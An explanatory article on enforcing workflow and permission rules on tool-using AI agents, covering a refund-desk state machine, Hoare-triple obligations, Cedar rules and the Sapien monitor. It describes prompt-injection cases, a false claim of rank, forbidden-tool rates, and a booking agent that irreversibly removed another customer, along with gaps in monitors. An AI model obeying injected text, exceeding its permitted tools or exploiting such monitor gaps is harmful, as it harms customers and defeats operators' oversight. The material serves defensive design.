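# Checking tool-using AI agents against workflow and permission specifications

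## Agents, tools, roles and workflow rules

An AI agent is software in which a large language model (LLM), the kind of model behind chatbots, chooses actions and ordinary program code carries them out. Each action is a tool call, a request to run a named function with given arguments, such as pay(order 12, $40). Companies use agents to answer customers, handle purchases and maintain computers, and most of that work comes with rules about who may do what, and when. For example, a clerk may prepare a payment but only a manager may approve it, and a technician must save the evidence from a hacked machine before restoring it. A specification, or policy, is a written set of such rules that defines which calls each party may make, in which state of a task and after which earlier calls.

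Checking an agent against a specification means using a program to establish that the agent's calls stay within the rules. Engineers have checked other software this way for decades, but the need is more pressing with agents because they act without a person watching each step and nobody can fully predict what they will do. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain considered the risk serious enough to recommend using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks.

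### The agent loop

An LLM by itself only produces text. To act, it needs a surrounding program, called the harness. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes how the harness interacts with Claude models. The harness sends the model a prompt containing the user's message and a list of the available tools, with the arguments each one takes. The model replies with either a final answer or a structured request for a tool. If it requests a tool, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back. This repeats until the model's reply contains no tool request.

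Suppose a customer writes that the kettle in order 12 arrived broken. The model might first reply with a request to look up the order. The harness queries the shop's database and returns the price, $40, and the model then replies with a request to open a $40 refund. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the same cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and notes that a single user message could set off hundreds of tool calls before the agent stops.

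The model never accesses the database or the bank directly. Ordinary code always carries out its requests, and whoever runs that code can add a check before it acts. For a few tools, such as Anthropic's web search, the code runs on the model company's servers, and the customer usually sees the call only after it has happened. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) calls the gap between the model's decision and the resulting event the "execution boundary" and argues that enforcement is possible only there.

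### Why a rule in the prompt does not bind

The easiest way to give an agent a rule, such as never paying a refund that a supervisor has not approved, is to write it into the prompt. The model then receives the rule as more text. Bolin writes that Codex labels each piece of its prompt as system, developer, user or assistant text to indicate how much weight it should have. The label does not enforce the rule, so if the model requests an unapproved payment anyway, a harness with no check of its own will run the request. *Agentic security*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, points out that the same prompt can produce a compliant response on one request and a violation on the next.

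Agents deviate from their task in two ways. In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material the agent will read, such as an email or a web page, and the agent follows them as if its user had given them. In unprompted drift, the agent misreads a result or takes a shortcut nobody asked for, without an attacker's involvement.

A job applicant might, for instance, hide a line in a CV telling the model to approve the candidate for interview. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, uses this example to explain why the problem is so hard to fix. Databases once had a similar weakness, in which text from a web form could run as a command, and programmers fixed it by passing commands and data separately. An LLM has no such separation, because it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from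 all the text so far, whoever wrote it. As for drift, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention in August to an assistant that a user had asked to book gym classes. It made bookings further ahead than the gym permitted and removed another customer from a waiting list, and it could not undo the removal.

How often a model breaks a rule written in its prompt depends heavily on the model. In *Prompts Don't Protect*, Uppala (2026) gave three models 200 tasks that tempted them to use a forbidden tool. The prompt listed the permitted tools by name and forbade the rest. Llama 3.1 8B chose a forbidden tool in 4% of tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 in 11.5% and Qwen 2.5 7B in 37%. Haiku did so in 22% of the 50 tasks that used a false claim of rank, such as someone claiming to be the CFO and telling it to override the controls. Uppala then enforced the same rule with a proxy, a program between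 the model and its tools. The proxy hid the forbidden tools and blocked any call to them, and the rate fell to zero for all three models.

That zero follows from the design, so it should carry over to any model as long as the proxy's own records are sound. The other figures are less likely to carry over, because the models are small or ageing and the experiment forced them to pick a tool. In a separate test, Uppala gave the models 100 requests that no permitted tool could satisfy and let them decline. Haiku called no tool in 99% of these cases.

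Policy text can also increase violations. In *SOCpilot*, Barbieri, Meneses and colleagues (2026) had two models draft response plans for 200 real security incidents from one financial-sector organisation. Adding the policy to the prompt made Claude Sonnet 4.6 propose many more violations and GPT-5.2 slightly fewer. A fixed rule-checking program then removed 466 unapproved actions from the plans without reducing their overlap with what human analysts had done in the same cases. Also, no policy wording helps if the prompt lacks the facts the rule depends on, such as whether the supervisor has approved a refund. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) withheld such facts in its tests, and each model broke the rules in 54 to 59 of 60 risky cases.

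Models are, however, getting much harder to mislead. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 leading models of late 2025. Of these attempts, 8,648 succeeded. Every model was vulnerable, with success rates ranging from 0.5% to 8.5%. The attackers could see the conversation and knew the exact action they had to trigger, so real attackers would probably succeed less often. By July 2026, according to *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier on Security, 2026), the success rate against Claude Opus 5 on a benchmark of such attacks was 0.2% for a single attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts. The best model from any other company had a rate of 16.5% within 15 attempts. *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* (The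 Decoder) reports that attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios.

Given these numbers, an operator might reasonably rely on the prompt to enforce a low-stakes rule. That is harder to justify for payments, because an attacker can try again, the desk handles the same kind of request thousands of times, and money wrongly sent may not be recoverable. The injection benchmarks also do not measure drift.

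Enforcing rules outside the model can make an agent less useful. In *AIRGuard* (2026), policy text in the prompt cut the success rate of attacks from 22% to 17%. A guard that inspected each tool call cut it to 4%, but also lowered the agent's utility score from 86% to 75%. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers from Google, several universities and other companies, accepts such a loss on principle. It argues that designers should treat the model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats the programs it runs, and enforce the rules around it.

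### A refund workflow

A shop's refund desk can serve as a complete example of such rules. An agent does the paperwork and a human makes the decisions. The specification attaches permissions to roles, which are named groups of users or agents. Here the agent has the role of Clerk and the human has the role of Supervisor, so the shop can replace the agent or hire a second supervisor without rewriting the rules. A checking program needs a way to determine which role a caller holds. In Uppala's proxy, each agent has a signed digital token that identifies its role.

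Roles don't specify when an agent may use a tool. The Clerk needs to be able to pay refunds, but only those that have reached the right stage, and a plain list of permitted tools can't express that condition. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to refund whoever sent money last week. A list that includes the payment tool lets the agent pay any sum to any account.

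A specification expresses stages with a workflow state machine, which consists of a finite list of states that a task can be in and the calls that move it from one state to another. For example, a parcel might go from Packed to Shipped to Delivered. A refund at this desk has six states: None (no refund exists yet), Filed, Reviewed, Approved, Paid and Rejected. Six calls act on it.

| Call | Role | State before | State after | Effect |
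|---|---|---|---|---|
| file | Clerk | None | Filed | Opens the refund and records its amount |
| review | Clerk | Filed | Reviewed | Marks the paperwork as complete |
| approve | Supervisor | Reviewed | Approved | Stores the approved amount |
| reject | Supervisor | Reviewed | Rejected | Closes the refund without payment |
| edit_amount | Clerk | Filed, Reviewed or Approved | Unchanged | Changes the recorded amount |
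| pay | Clerk | Approved | Paid | Sends the recorded amount to the customer |

No call moves a refund out of Paid or Rejected, so those states are final. The table lists every permitted combination of call, role and state, and any other combination is denied. For example, the Clerk cannot approve anything, and nobody can pay a refund that is still Filed. Security engineers call this default-deny. According to Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control*, Gee Rittenhouse of AWS and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training body, consider default-deny, applied by a program to each tool call, the most critical pattern for securing agents.

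On top of the table the shop has one rule to uphold: the amount paid never exceeds the amount approved.

A trace is the ordered record of calls and results in one run. For the broken kettle, the calls might be file for $40, review, approve and pay, and the customer would receive $40 at the end. If the Supervisor had turned the claim down, the third call would have been reject, and the trace would have ended there.

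The shop's rule is a safety property, meaning that a finite trace can violate it permanently. Once $50 has been paid on a $40 approval, no later event can undo the violation. "Never pay before approval" is also a safety property. "Every refund that the Clerk files eventually gets a decision" is a liveness property, because the decision may still come however long the customer has waited. Blocking calls cannot guarantee a liveness property. Tiffany and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own system, because if an injected instruction makes the agent stop working, there is no unauthorised call to block.

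A monitor is a program outside the model that checks every proposed call and allows or denies it before it runs. If the agent requests payment for order 12 while the refund is still Reviewed, the monitor finds no matching row and denies the call.

The word "every" in that definition makes it hard to satisfy. Bolin mentions that the sandbox in Codex, which restricts what commands can reach, covers only the agent's own command-line tool, and that tools from outside suppliers have to provide their own protection. The monitor must also look up the facts afresh each time. Guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate describes a customer-support agent that relies on permissions stored at start-up. An attacker who has taken over one of its components uses those outdated permissions to reach account functions, and from there the agents that handle billing and refunds. The monitor, the specification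 and the computer they run on all belong to the trusted base, the parts that a guarantee assumes to be correct.

Before a program can check the refund desk, someone has to break the table and the rule into obligations, which are conditions the program can test one at a time. Engineers can then use one of three methods. They can run a monitor that blocks each bad call when the agent proposes it. They can search in advance through every run of a workflow model, up to a chosen number of calls, for a counterexample, which is a concrete sequence of calls that breaks the rule. Or they can prove that no run of any length breaks the rule, by finding a statement that is true at the start and stays true after every permitted call. The methods differ in how much engineers must know about the workflow, and about what each tool actually does, before they let the agent act.

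## Turning a workflow and its permissions into checkable obligations

An obligation usually covers a single call and requires that, if one condition holds before the call, another holds after it. In *Formal Verification of Workflow Policies for Smart Contracts in Azure Blockchain* (2019), Wang, Lahiri and colleagues showed how to derive such obligations mechanically from a workflow with roles. Smart contracts are programs that run on a blockchain. A blockchain is a shared ledger whose past entries nobody can change, so mistakes there are as hard to reverse as a payment to the wrong customer.

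These contracts ran on Azure Blockchain Workbench, a Microsoft service for building business applications such as asset sales. A customer uploaded two files, a policy and a contract. The policy described the workflow's states, its roles and the actions open to each role. The contract, a program written in Solidity, carried out those actions. The Workbench used the policy to determine which actions to offer each user, but nothing ensured that the contract followed it. A user could choose an action that the policy allowed, and the contract could then move the workflow into a state that the policy did not list.

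Wang and colleagues therefore used the policy as the specification and checked the contract against it. In Microsoft Research's *Researchers work to secure Azure Blockchain smart contracts with formal verification*, Lahiri says the attraction is that customers had to write the policy anyway, so nobody has to produce a separate formal specification first. A company that has already written down its refund procedure for human staff would have a similar advantage.

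### The policy language

A Workbench policy is a pair (R, W). R is a set of global roles and W is a set of workflows. Each workflow is an ordered list of seven parts:

⟨S, s0, Rw, F, F0, ac0, γ⟩

Microsoft's simplest sample application, HelloBlockchain, has all seven. In it, one user posts a request, another answers, and the first can then post a new request.

| Part | Meaning | In HelloBlockchain |
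|---|---|---|
| S | The states | Request, Respond |
| s0 | The initial state | Request |
| Rw | The instance roles, each filled by one user for one run of the workflow | Requestor, Responder |
| F | The actions, which are functions that users can call | SendRequest, SendResponse |
| F0 | The constructor, the function that starts a new run | Stores the first request and its sender |
| ac0 | The initiator role, whose members may start a run | Requestor |
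| γ | The transitions | Two, given below |

A transition has the form (s1, f, ac, S2). It means that in state s1, a caller who holds the role ac may call the function f, and the workflow must then be in one of the states in S2. S2 is a set because the same call can have more than one proper outcome. A vote, for example, might leave a proposal Pending or make it Passed, depending on the count. HelloBlockchain has these two transitions:

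- (Request, SendResponse, any Responder, {Respond})
- (Respond, SendRequest, this run's Requestor, {Request})

The first uses a global role, so any member of the Responder group can answer. The second uses an instance role, so only the user who started the exchange can continue it, even though many users may belong to the Requestor group. An insurer could use the same two kinds of role to let any adjuster assess a claim but only the person who filed it withdraw it.

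### Hoare triples and semantic conformance

To state what the contract must do, Wang and colleagues use Hoare triples, a notation that takes its name from the computer scientist Tony Hoare. A triple has the form

{before} call {after}

and means that whenever the first condition holds and the call runs to completion, the second condition holds at the end. For example, {x = 3} add 1 to x {x = 4} is a true triple. {x > 0} add 1 to x {x = 4} is false, because x might start at 7.

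The contract must first have the right parts: a function for each action, a variable that holds the current state, and a way to tell who is calling. It then semantically conforms to the policy if two families of triples hold. The first family, initiation, covers the start of a run:

{sender ∈ ac0} F0(v1, …, vk) {state = s0}

If someone with the initiator role starts a run, the run begins in the initial state. The symbol ∈ means "is a member of", and v1 to vk are whatever arguments the caller supplies. The second family, consecution, has one triple for each transition (s1, f, ac, S2):

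{sender ∈ ac and state = s1} f(v1, …, vk) {state ∈ S2}

If a permitted caller makes the call in the right state, the workflow moves to the state the policy specifies. HelloBlockchain yields three triples, one for the constructor and one for each transition. Each triple covers a single step, but together they cover runs of permitted calls of any length, because every such run consists of the constructor followed by a sequence of transitions.

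### From triples to assertions

A triple becomes testable when a programmer turns it into an assertion, a line of code that fails if a stated condition is false. Solidity makes this easy, because a programmer can attach a wrapper to a function and have it run extra code before and after the function's own. Around SendRequest, the wrapper does the following:

1. Save the current state as oldState and the current Requestor as oldRequestor.
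2. Run SendRequest.
3. Assert that if the sender is oldRequestor and oldState is Respond, then the state is now Request.

The wrapper saves the old values because the function may overwrite them. For example, SendResponse records its caller as the new Responder, so a test against the new value would always succeed. When several transitions use the same function, the wrapper asserts each transition's condition.

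Global roles needed different treatment because the blockchain had no record of who belonged to them. In the wrapper for SendResponse, Wang and colleagues replaced the role test with nondet(), a function with no definition, so a verifier must allow for both true and false. They note that "true" can safely replace nondet(). The role test appears only in the "if" half of the assertion, so the assertion holds automatically when the test is false, and only the true case needs checking.

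The simplified assertion can also run as a live check, because it compares two states instead of calling an undefined function, which a blockchain cannot execute. If the assertion fails during a real call, Solidity cancels the call and undoes its changes. Developers can therefore use the same line of code with a verifier before release, such as Wang and colleagues' VeriSol, and for monitoring afterwards.

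### Calls that the policy does not permit

Every consecution triple has the precondition that the sender holds the required role and the workflow is in the right state. If either condition is false, the triple requires nothing. A payment function that pays anyone who asks can therefore conform, as long as it moves to the correct next state when someone with the required role asks.

HelloBlockchain is itself an example. In the published version, SendRequest begins with a line that cancels the call unless the sender is the stored Requestor. A programmer could delete that line and every assertion would still hold. SendResponse has no such line, so any user can call it, even after someone has answered, and replace both the answer and the name of the Responder. The contract still passed verification. The Workbench would have hidden the problem because it offered users only the actions that the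 policy gave them, but a call that reached the contract another way would have succeeded.

Other samples have the same gap. *Modal Abstractions for Smart Contract Validation* (Godoy, Capretto and colleagues, 2025) compares repaired versions of Microsoft's samples with their diagrams. In one sample, for sharing locked files, the diagram reserves a transition for the third party who wants access, but the code does not limit the call to that party. In another, which tracks refrigerated goods, the diagram assigns one call to each of two trading partners, but the code lets either partner make both calls. The fault could lie in the diagram or in the code. Either way, the triples cannot reveal it, because they never test what happens when the wrong party makes a call.

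A contract can also conform while making the opposite error, rejecting calls it should accept. A triple applies only to calls that run to completion, so a contract that cancelled every call would satisfy every triple. Godoy and colleagues planted a less obvious bug of this kind in an auction contract with a 10% fee. If the bids are 1 and 10 coins, the contract holds 11. After the losing bidder takes back 1, 10 remain. Closing the auction requires paying the seller 10 and the owner a fee of 1, so the closing call fails every time.

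To find such bugs, Godoy and colleagues distinguish "may" transitions, which can succeed in at least one of the situations a state represents, from "must" transitions, which can succeed in all of them, given suitable arguments. In the faulty auction, closing is only a may transition, but an auditor would expect a must transition.

For an agent that handles money, wrongly accepted calls are the more serious problem. A misled model can propose any call in any state, including all the calls that consecution ignores. The specification therefore needs one more obligation, which is an addition to the scheme of Wang and colleagues and does not appear in their paper. Call a transition enabled if it starts from the current state, uses the function in question and names a role that the sender holds. The refusal obligation is then:

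{no transition is enabled for this sender, f and state} f(v1, …, vk) {the call is denied and the state is unchanged}

"State" here must cover everything the tool can affect, including the stored amounts and the bank account, except the log entry that records the denial. If it meant only a label such as Filed or Approved, a payment tool could leave the label at Reviewed, send the money anyway, and still satisfy the condition.

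*Security Property Verification by Transition Model* (Hu, 2025), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes models in which a request that leads to no accepting state receives the policy's default permission and leaves the model's state unchanged. If the default is to deny, this amounts to the refusal obligation. But Hu builds this behavior into the model of the policy, and an obligation on the tools must also hold for the code that runs.

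The refund desk has six calls, six states and two roles, which gives 72 combinations of call, state and role. The table permits eight of them, counting edit_amount once for each state in which the Clerk may use it. Initiation and consecution cover those eight. Only the refusal obligation covers the other 64, which include a Clerk approving a refund and a Clerk paying one that is still Filed.

The shortcut with "true" does not work for refusals, because it assumes that every caller holds every role. The checker then treats a Clerk's call to approve as enabled and never requires a denial. A refusal check needs the real list of who holds which role. HelloBlockchain's contract could not have enforced its Responder role because it had no such list, but a company that runs an agent can usually look up roles in its staff directory.

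### One caller with two roles

The obligations can contradict each other when one caller holds two roles. This can happen in Microsoft's AssetTransfer sample, a workflow for selling valuable assets. Truffle Suite's *Asset Transfer Sample for Azure Blockchain Workbench* explains that an inspector and an appraiser first approve the purchase, which puts the sale in the state Notional Acceptance. The buyer and the owner then each confirm by calling the same function, Accept. The state must become Seller Accepted if the owner confirms first and Buyer Accepted if the buyer does, so a first call from someone who is both would have to produce both states.

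Suppose the owner has made an offer on their own asset and so is also the buyer. When that person calls Accept, both triples apply and require the workflow to be in two different states at once, so no code that completes the call can satisfy both.

Microsoft's programmers avoided the problem in an earlier function, MakeOffer, which cancels any offer from the asset's owner. *28. Azure Blockchain Workbench 使用(2)Asset Transfer*, a tutorial on the Taiwanese developer site iT邦幫忙, reproduces the code, including a comment beside the check that describes it as "not expressible in the current specification language". The policy language could require the caller to be a certain party but could not exclude a party. The correctness of Accept therefore depended on a check in MakeOffer that the policy did not mention.

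In the refund table, each pair of call and state belongs to only one role, so the table's consecution triples cannot conflict. But refusals written separately for each role can conflict with permissions. For example, "deny approve to every Clerk" contradicts "let every Supervisor approve a Reviewed refund" when one person holds both roles. The refusal obligation above avoids this because it applies only when none of the caller's roles enables the call.

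That person could then both file a refund and approve it. Security engineers guard against this with separation of duty, the principle that no single user should have enough privileges to misuse the system alone. In Hu's example, the person who authorises paychecks should not also be able to prepare them. A shop can enforce the principle in advance, by never giving one person both roles, or at the time of the call. To enforce it at the time of the call, the refund desk could store whoever filed a refund in an instance role called Filer and add "the caller is not the Filer" to the conditions for approve. Small shops may prefer this version because two people can then hold both roles and cover for each other.

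### The same obligations for an agent

For an agent, the tools' code and the gateway in front of it replace the contract. A gateway is a program that receives every tool call and passes on only those it accepts, so it is the natural place for a monitor. The call that opens a task, such as `file`, replaces the constructor. The sender and the state variable also have counterparts, but the agent's operator has to build them, whereas a blockchain provides both.

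On a blockchain, the platform attaches the caller's address to each call, and the caller cannot choose it. In an agent system, the gateway has to identify the caller from a credential that the model cannot alter, such as the signed token in Uppala's proxy. It must never take the caller's role from the arguments of the call, since a model that has read a malicious email might well enter "Supervisor" as the role.

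An agent also acts for someone, so each call involves both the agent and the person or organisation it acts for. If a junior employee asks an agent to approve a refund and the gateway checks only the agent's permissions, the employee can get a refund approved without having permission to approve it. The usual remedy is to require that both parties have permission. Hu describes the general form, in which several organisations share a resource and each one's policy must grant a request. This remedy does not suit every workflow. Customers of the shop have no role at the refund desk, so requiring them to have one would block every refund they ask for. In that workflow the Clerk agent acts for the shop, and the specification should include this fact.

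The state variable becomes a record in the company's database. Only a contract's own functions can change its state, but a database record may also be changed in other ways, such as by an employee correcting a refund by hand. In the Microsoft Research article, Lahiri lists executing one step at a time among the advantages of smart contracts. A gateway that handles two pay calls at once could read the refund as Approved both times and send the money twice. It can prevent this by locking the record until the first call has finished.

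We can now write out the obligations for approve and pay. Each refund has a recorded amount, an approved amount and a paid amount. The letter a stands for any sum of money.

| Obligation | Before | Call | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve, permitted | Caller is a Supervisor, state = Reviewed, recorded = a | approve | state = Approved, approved = a |
| Approve, refused | Caller is not a Supervisor, or state ≠ Reviewed | approve | Call denied, nothing else changed |
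| Pay, permitted | Caller is a Clerk, state = Approved, recorded = a | pay | state = Paid, paid = a |
| Pay, refused | Caller is not a Clerk, or state ≠ Approved | pay | Call denied, nothing else changed |
| Pay, amount | Caller is a Clerk, state = Approved | pay | paid ≤ approved |

The letter a stands for the same value on both sides of a triple. Without it, approve could store any figure and still satisfy its obligation by setting the state to Approved.

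The two "permitted" rows are slightly too strict for real tools. When a bank's server is down, `pay` returns an error message, and the call still counts as finished, unlike a cancelled blockchain call. A practical version would add "or the call reports a failure and nothing has changed" to the right-hand side. A gateway that refused every call would then pass, as it would under the original triples, so the shop would need a separate test to check that ordinary refunds go through.

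The last row is the shop's own rule, and it is the only one that the code of pay cannot guarantee under the current refund table. The table has pay send the recorded amount, which is a separate field from the approved amount. If a refund has $50 recorded and $40 approved, pay would send $50 and break the rule. The shop could make pay deny the call whenever the recorded amount exceeds the approved amount. Alternatively, it could show that no sequence of permitted calls leads to such a refund, which would require examining all the other calls too.

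If the shop chooses the comparison, a live check has to run before the payment and predict its result, which is easy here because both amounts are already in the database. Wang and colleagues place their assertions after the function body, which is safe on a blockchain because a failed assertion undoes the call. An assertion that runs after `pay` could only detect a bad payment once the money had gone.

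### Rules about whole runs

Permissions can also be turned into a state machine and checked outside blockchains. Hu sets out the general procedure for access-control policies. An engineer describes the policy as a transition model, converts it into an automaton (a formally defined state machine), writes the desired property as a logical formula, and gives both to a program called a model checker. If the property fails, a checker such as NuSMV returns a counterexample.

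Simple policies need only two states, grant and deny. Others depend on what has already happened. One of Hu's automata represents a workflow that allows access P2 only after P1, and P3 only after P2, much as pay must follow approve at the refund desk. Every automaton must return exactly one decision for each request. This is harder to ensure when an engineer combines several policies, because the combination may both grant and deny the same request, or do neither. AssetTransfer's double role was a similar conflict, but between obligations from a single policy.

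The formulas use temporal logic, which adds operators for time to the ordinary "and", "or" and "not". One of Hu's examples concerns two processes that share a resource which only one may use at a time:

AG ¬(s1 ∧ s3)

Here s1 means that process 1 is using the resource, and s3 means that process 2 is. The symbol ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". A stands for "on all paths", meaning in every possible run of the system, and G stands for "globally", meaning at every point along a path. The formula therefore states that the two processes never use the resource at the same time in any possible run.

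Small differences in the form of these formulas change their meaning. To express that a policy denies improper requests, Hu uses formulas of the shape AG(p) → AF(q), where F means "eventually", and explains them as "whenever p holds, q will eventually follow". Under the usual rules, however, such a formula requires q only if p holds at every point of every run. Hu's explanation matches AG(p → AF q) instead. Even that version is too weak for payments, because a gateway could satisfy it by sending the money first and denying the request later, whereas the refusal obligation requires a denial of the call itself.

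The shop's rule fits the simpler pattern:

AG ¬(paid > approved)

The formula covers every point of every run, so calls that never contact the bank can matter as much as `pay`. Any call that changes the recorded or approved amount could lead to a later violation.

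## The case for checking every call while the agent runs

A gateway can check an obligation when the agent proposes a call. Supporters of this approach argue that nobody can analyse an LLM well enough to list what it will do next, but a program in front of the tools can still stop any call that breaks a rule. In AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, Liana Hadarean and Jean-Baptiste Tristan conclude that engineers should treat the model as an untrusted actor and put the controls at the boundary between the model and its tools.

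To decide on a call, a monitor needs the rules, the proposed call and a record of what has happened so far. These are all available when the call arrives, so the monitor doesn't have to predict later calls. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a document containing a planted instruction and then tries to send an email. The monitor only has to determine what the agent had read beforehand, not why it chose to send the email. The same rules therefore apply even if a company switches to a new model or an attacker takes complete control of the old one.

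Hadarean and Tristan also compare this approach with the alternatives. A company could fix every step of the workflow in code, but then the agent could not adapt, which was the reason for using an agent. It could have a person approve each call, but people tire of approving calls. It could put checks inside each tool, but rules scattered across dozens of tools are hard to audit. With one checkpoint in front of all the tools, the agent can plan freely within limits that an auditor can read in one place.

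### Rules that judge one call at a time

Cedar is an open-source language from AWS for writing permission rules. Since March, as AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced, customers have been able to attach Cedar rules to the gateway between their agents and their tools. A rule names a principal (whoever is asking), an action and a resource, and can add conditions. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* includes a rule for a refund tool, which in plain words is:

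*permit* process_refund *when* the user is John *and* the amount < 500

The requirement behind it was a limit of "$500 or less", so the rule wrongly denies a refund of exactly $500.

For each request, Cedar reaches a decision in this order:

1. If any matching rule says "forbid", deny the request.
2. Otherwise, if at least one matching rule says "permit", allow it.
3. Otherwise, deny it.

*Cedar* (2024), a paper on the design of the Cedar language, illustrates the first step with an intern called Aaron. One rule lets him create task lists, but another forbids interns from creating them, so Cedar denies his request. Cedar rules contain no general loops and cannot change anything, so evaluation always finishes and the order of the rules doesn't matter.

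Errors are a weak point because Cedar ignores any rule that produces one, according to its documentation. Ignoring a "permit" rule can only make the result stricter, but ignoring a "forbid" rule may let through a call that the rule should have stopped. AWS reduces this risk by checking rules against the tools' descriptions in advance, which catches mistakes such as a reference to an argument that does not exist.

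Because the language is simple, a program can analyse a set of rules before anyone uses them. In one of AWS's examples, one rule permits refunds under $100 for gold customers, while another forbids refunds under $500 for gold and platinum customers. The second rule cancels the first, and the analysis reports the conflict.

The same simplicity limits what the rules can express. Cedar's rules are stateless, so each decision depends only on the request, which specifies who is asking, the action, the resource and the arguments. In the earlier example, a user wants to refund whoever sent them money last week. The agent lists the user's transactions, finds that Dana sent $60, and proposes send_money(Dana, $60). If an attacker had hijacked the agent, it might instead propose send_money(Mallory, $60). The two requests differ only in the recipient. A stateless rule could cap the amount or list approved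 recipients, but whoever wrote the rule did not know that Dana would be the right one. That information is in the result of an earlier call, which the request does not contain.

Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, describe Cedar as "stateless by design" and say this limits its use where the order of actions matters. Engineers often pair Cedar with a store of facts that its rules can use. That would be enough for the refund desk, because the gateway can look up each refund's state and amounts in the desk's database and add them to the request. But no database records which sender the agent has just looked up, so the monitor has to keep a history of the run to enforce a rule about that.

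### Sapien: following a run with an automaton

Sapien, the Google system by Tiffany and colleagues, keeps such a history. Before the agent starts, an LLM reads the user's request and the tools' documentation and writes a policy for that one task. The LLM does not see the emails or web pages the agent will read later, so an attacker cannot use them to influence the policy. The exception is when the task's details are in a document the user names, such as a to-do list, in which case Sapien writes part of the policy after the agent has fetched the document. Ordinary code then checks every call against the policy.

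A Sapien policy is a regular expression, a kind of pattern that programmers normally use to search text. Here the pattern describes sequences of tool calls instead of sequences of letters:

- `read_inbox . send_email` means the first call and then the second.
- `read_inbox + read_calendar` means one or the other.
- `search_web*` means any number of searches, including none.
- `A || B` means both A and B, with their steps mixed in any order.

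Sapien allows a call if the trace so far, plus the new call, could be the start of a sequence that matches the pattern. Under the first pattern above, it denies send_email until the agent has read the inbox.

To say "only to the sender just looked up", a policy also has to refer to data. It can store a call and its result in a variable, written with an @ sign, and then test later arguments against that variable. The tests are short Python functions called predicates. A policy for the request about last week's money might be:

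`list_transactions@past . send_money(recipient=PREDICATE(is_sender), amount=PREDICATE(is_amount))`

The predicates look up the proposed recipient and amount in `past`. Mallory does not appear there, so Sapien denies the payment. But each predicate tests only one argument, so if Dana had sent $60 and Lee $900 in the same week, this policy would also allow a $900 payment to Dana.

Some conditions are too vague to check in code, such as whether an email faithfully summarises a document. A predicate can check these by sending a yes-or-no question to another LLM. An attacker might fool that LLM, but the rest of the policy would still apply, so the email could go only to the permitted address.

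Sapien enforces a policy by compiling it into an automaton whose states mark how far the task has progressed. Two runs can reach the same state with different results stored in their variables, so Sapien decides on each call by tracking configurations, each of which is a state together with the current values of the variables. Several configurations can be active at once if the calls so far fit the policy in more than one way. Sapien denies a call that no active configuration permits. After a permitted call runs, Sapien advances every configuration that permitted it and discards the others.

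Tiffany and colleagues illustrate this with a user who wants an agent to forward Acme's invoice to accounting and reply to Bob's question. For each subtask, the agent searches the inbox and then acts. The invoice subtask moves from L0 to L1 after the search and to L2 after the invoice is forwarded, and it stores its search in the variable `inv`. The reply subtask moves from R0 to R1 to R2 in the same way and stores its search in `bob`. The policy leaves the search terms open because an agent looking for the invoice might search for "Acme" or "invoice".

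| Call | Active configurations afterwards |
|---|---|
| Start | L0, R0, with nothing stored |
| 1. Search for "Bob" | L1, R0, with inv = search 1 |
| | L0, R1, with bob = search 1 |
| 2. Search for "Acme" | L1, R1, with inv = search 1 and bob = search 2 |
| | L1, R1, with inv = search 2 and bob = search 1 |
| 3. Forward email 9 | L2, R1, with inv = search 2 and bob = search 1 |
| 4. Reply to email 7 | L2, R2, with inv = search 2 and bob = search 1 |

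The first search could belong to either subtask, so Sapien keeps both possibilities. In each, the second search must belong to the other subtask. The predicate for the third call requires email 9 to be an Acme invoice found by the search in `inv`. This is true in only one of the two possibilities, so Sapien discards the other and then checks the reply against the search for Bob. A monitor that had immediately assigned the first search to the invoice subtask would have wrongly blocked the invoice from being forwarded.

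The example also shows how a policy can be too strict. Each subtask includes exactly one search, so if the agent misspelt "Acme" and tried again, Sapien would deny the extra search. The policy could have allowed for this with an asterisk.

### How much Sapien rules out

Tiffany and colleagues tested Sapien with four models on two benchmarks. AgentDojo has 97 short tasks in areas such as banking and travel. Toolathlon has 108 longer tasks and more than 600 tools. For comparison, they had an LLM write an allowlist, a plain list of the tools the agent may use, for each task.

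| Test | Attack instances | Ruled out by allowlist | Ruled out by Sapien |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, four models | 949 | 82.7–86.8% | 93.2–95.2% |
| Toolathlon, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 212 | 32.4% | 64.6% |
| 20 Toolathlon tasks, four models | 40 | 22.5–35.0% | 62.5–85.0% |

These percentages measure how much protection the policy would give if the model's own resistance to injection failed. Instead of counting live attacks, Tiffany and colleagues assumed that the attacker already controlled the agent and could fool every LLM that evaluated a predicate, and checked whether the policy allowed any sequence of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. Automated checks settled some cases, for example by finding that the policy forbade a tool the attack needed. An adversarial agent looked for ways around the policy, and the researchers judged the remaining cases by hand. An agent without a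 policy scores 0%, however well its model resists injection, although most of these attacks would probably fail in a live test because current models resist most injections. The figures could be slightly too high if both the adversarial agent and the researchers missed a way around the policy.

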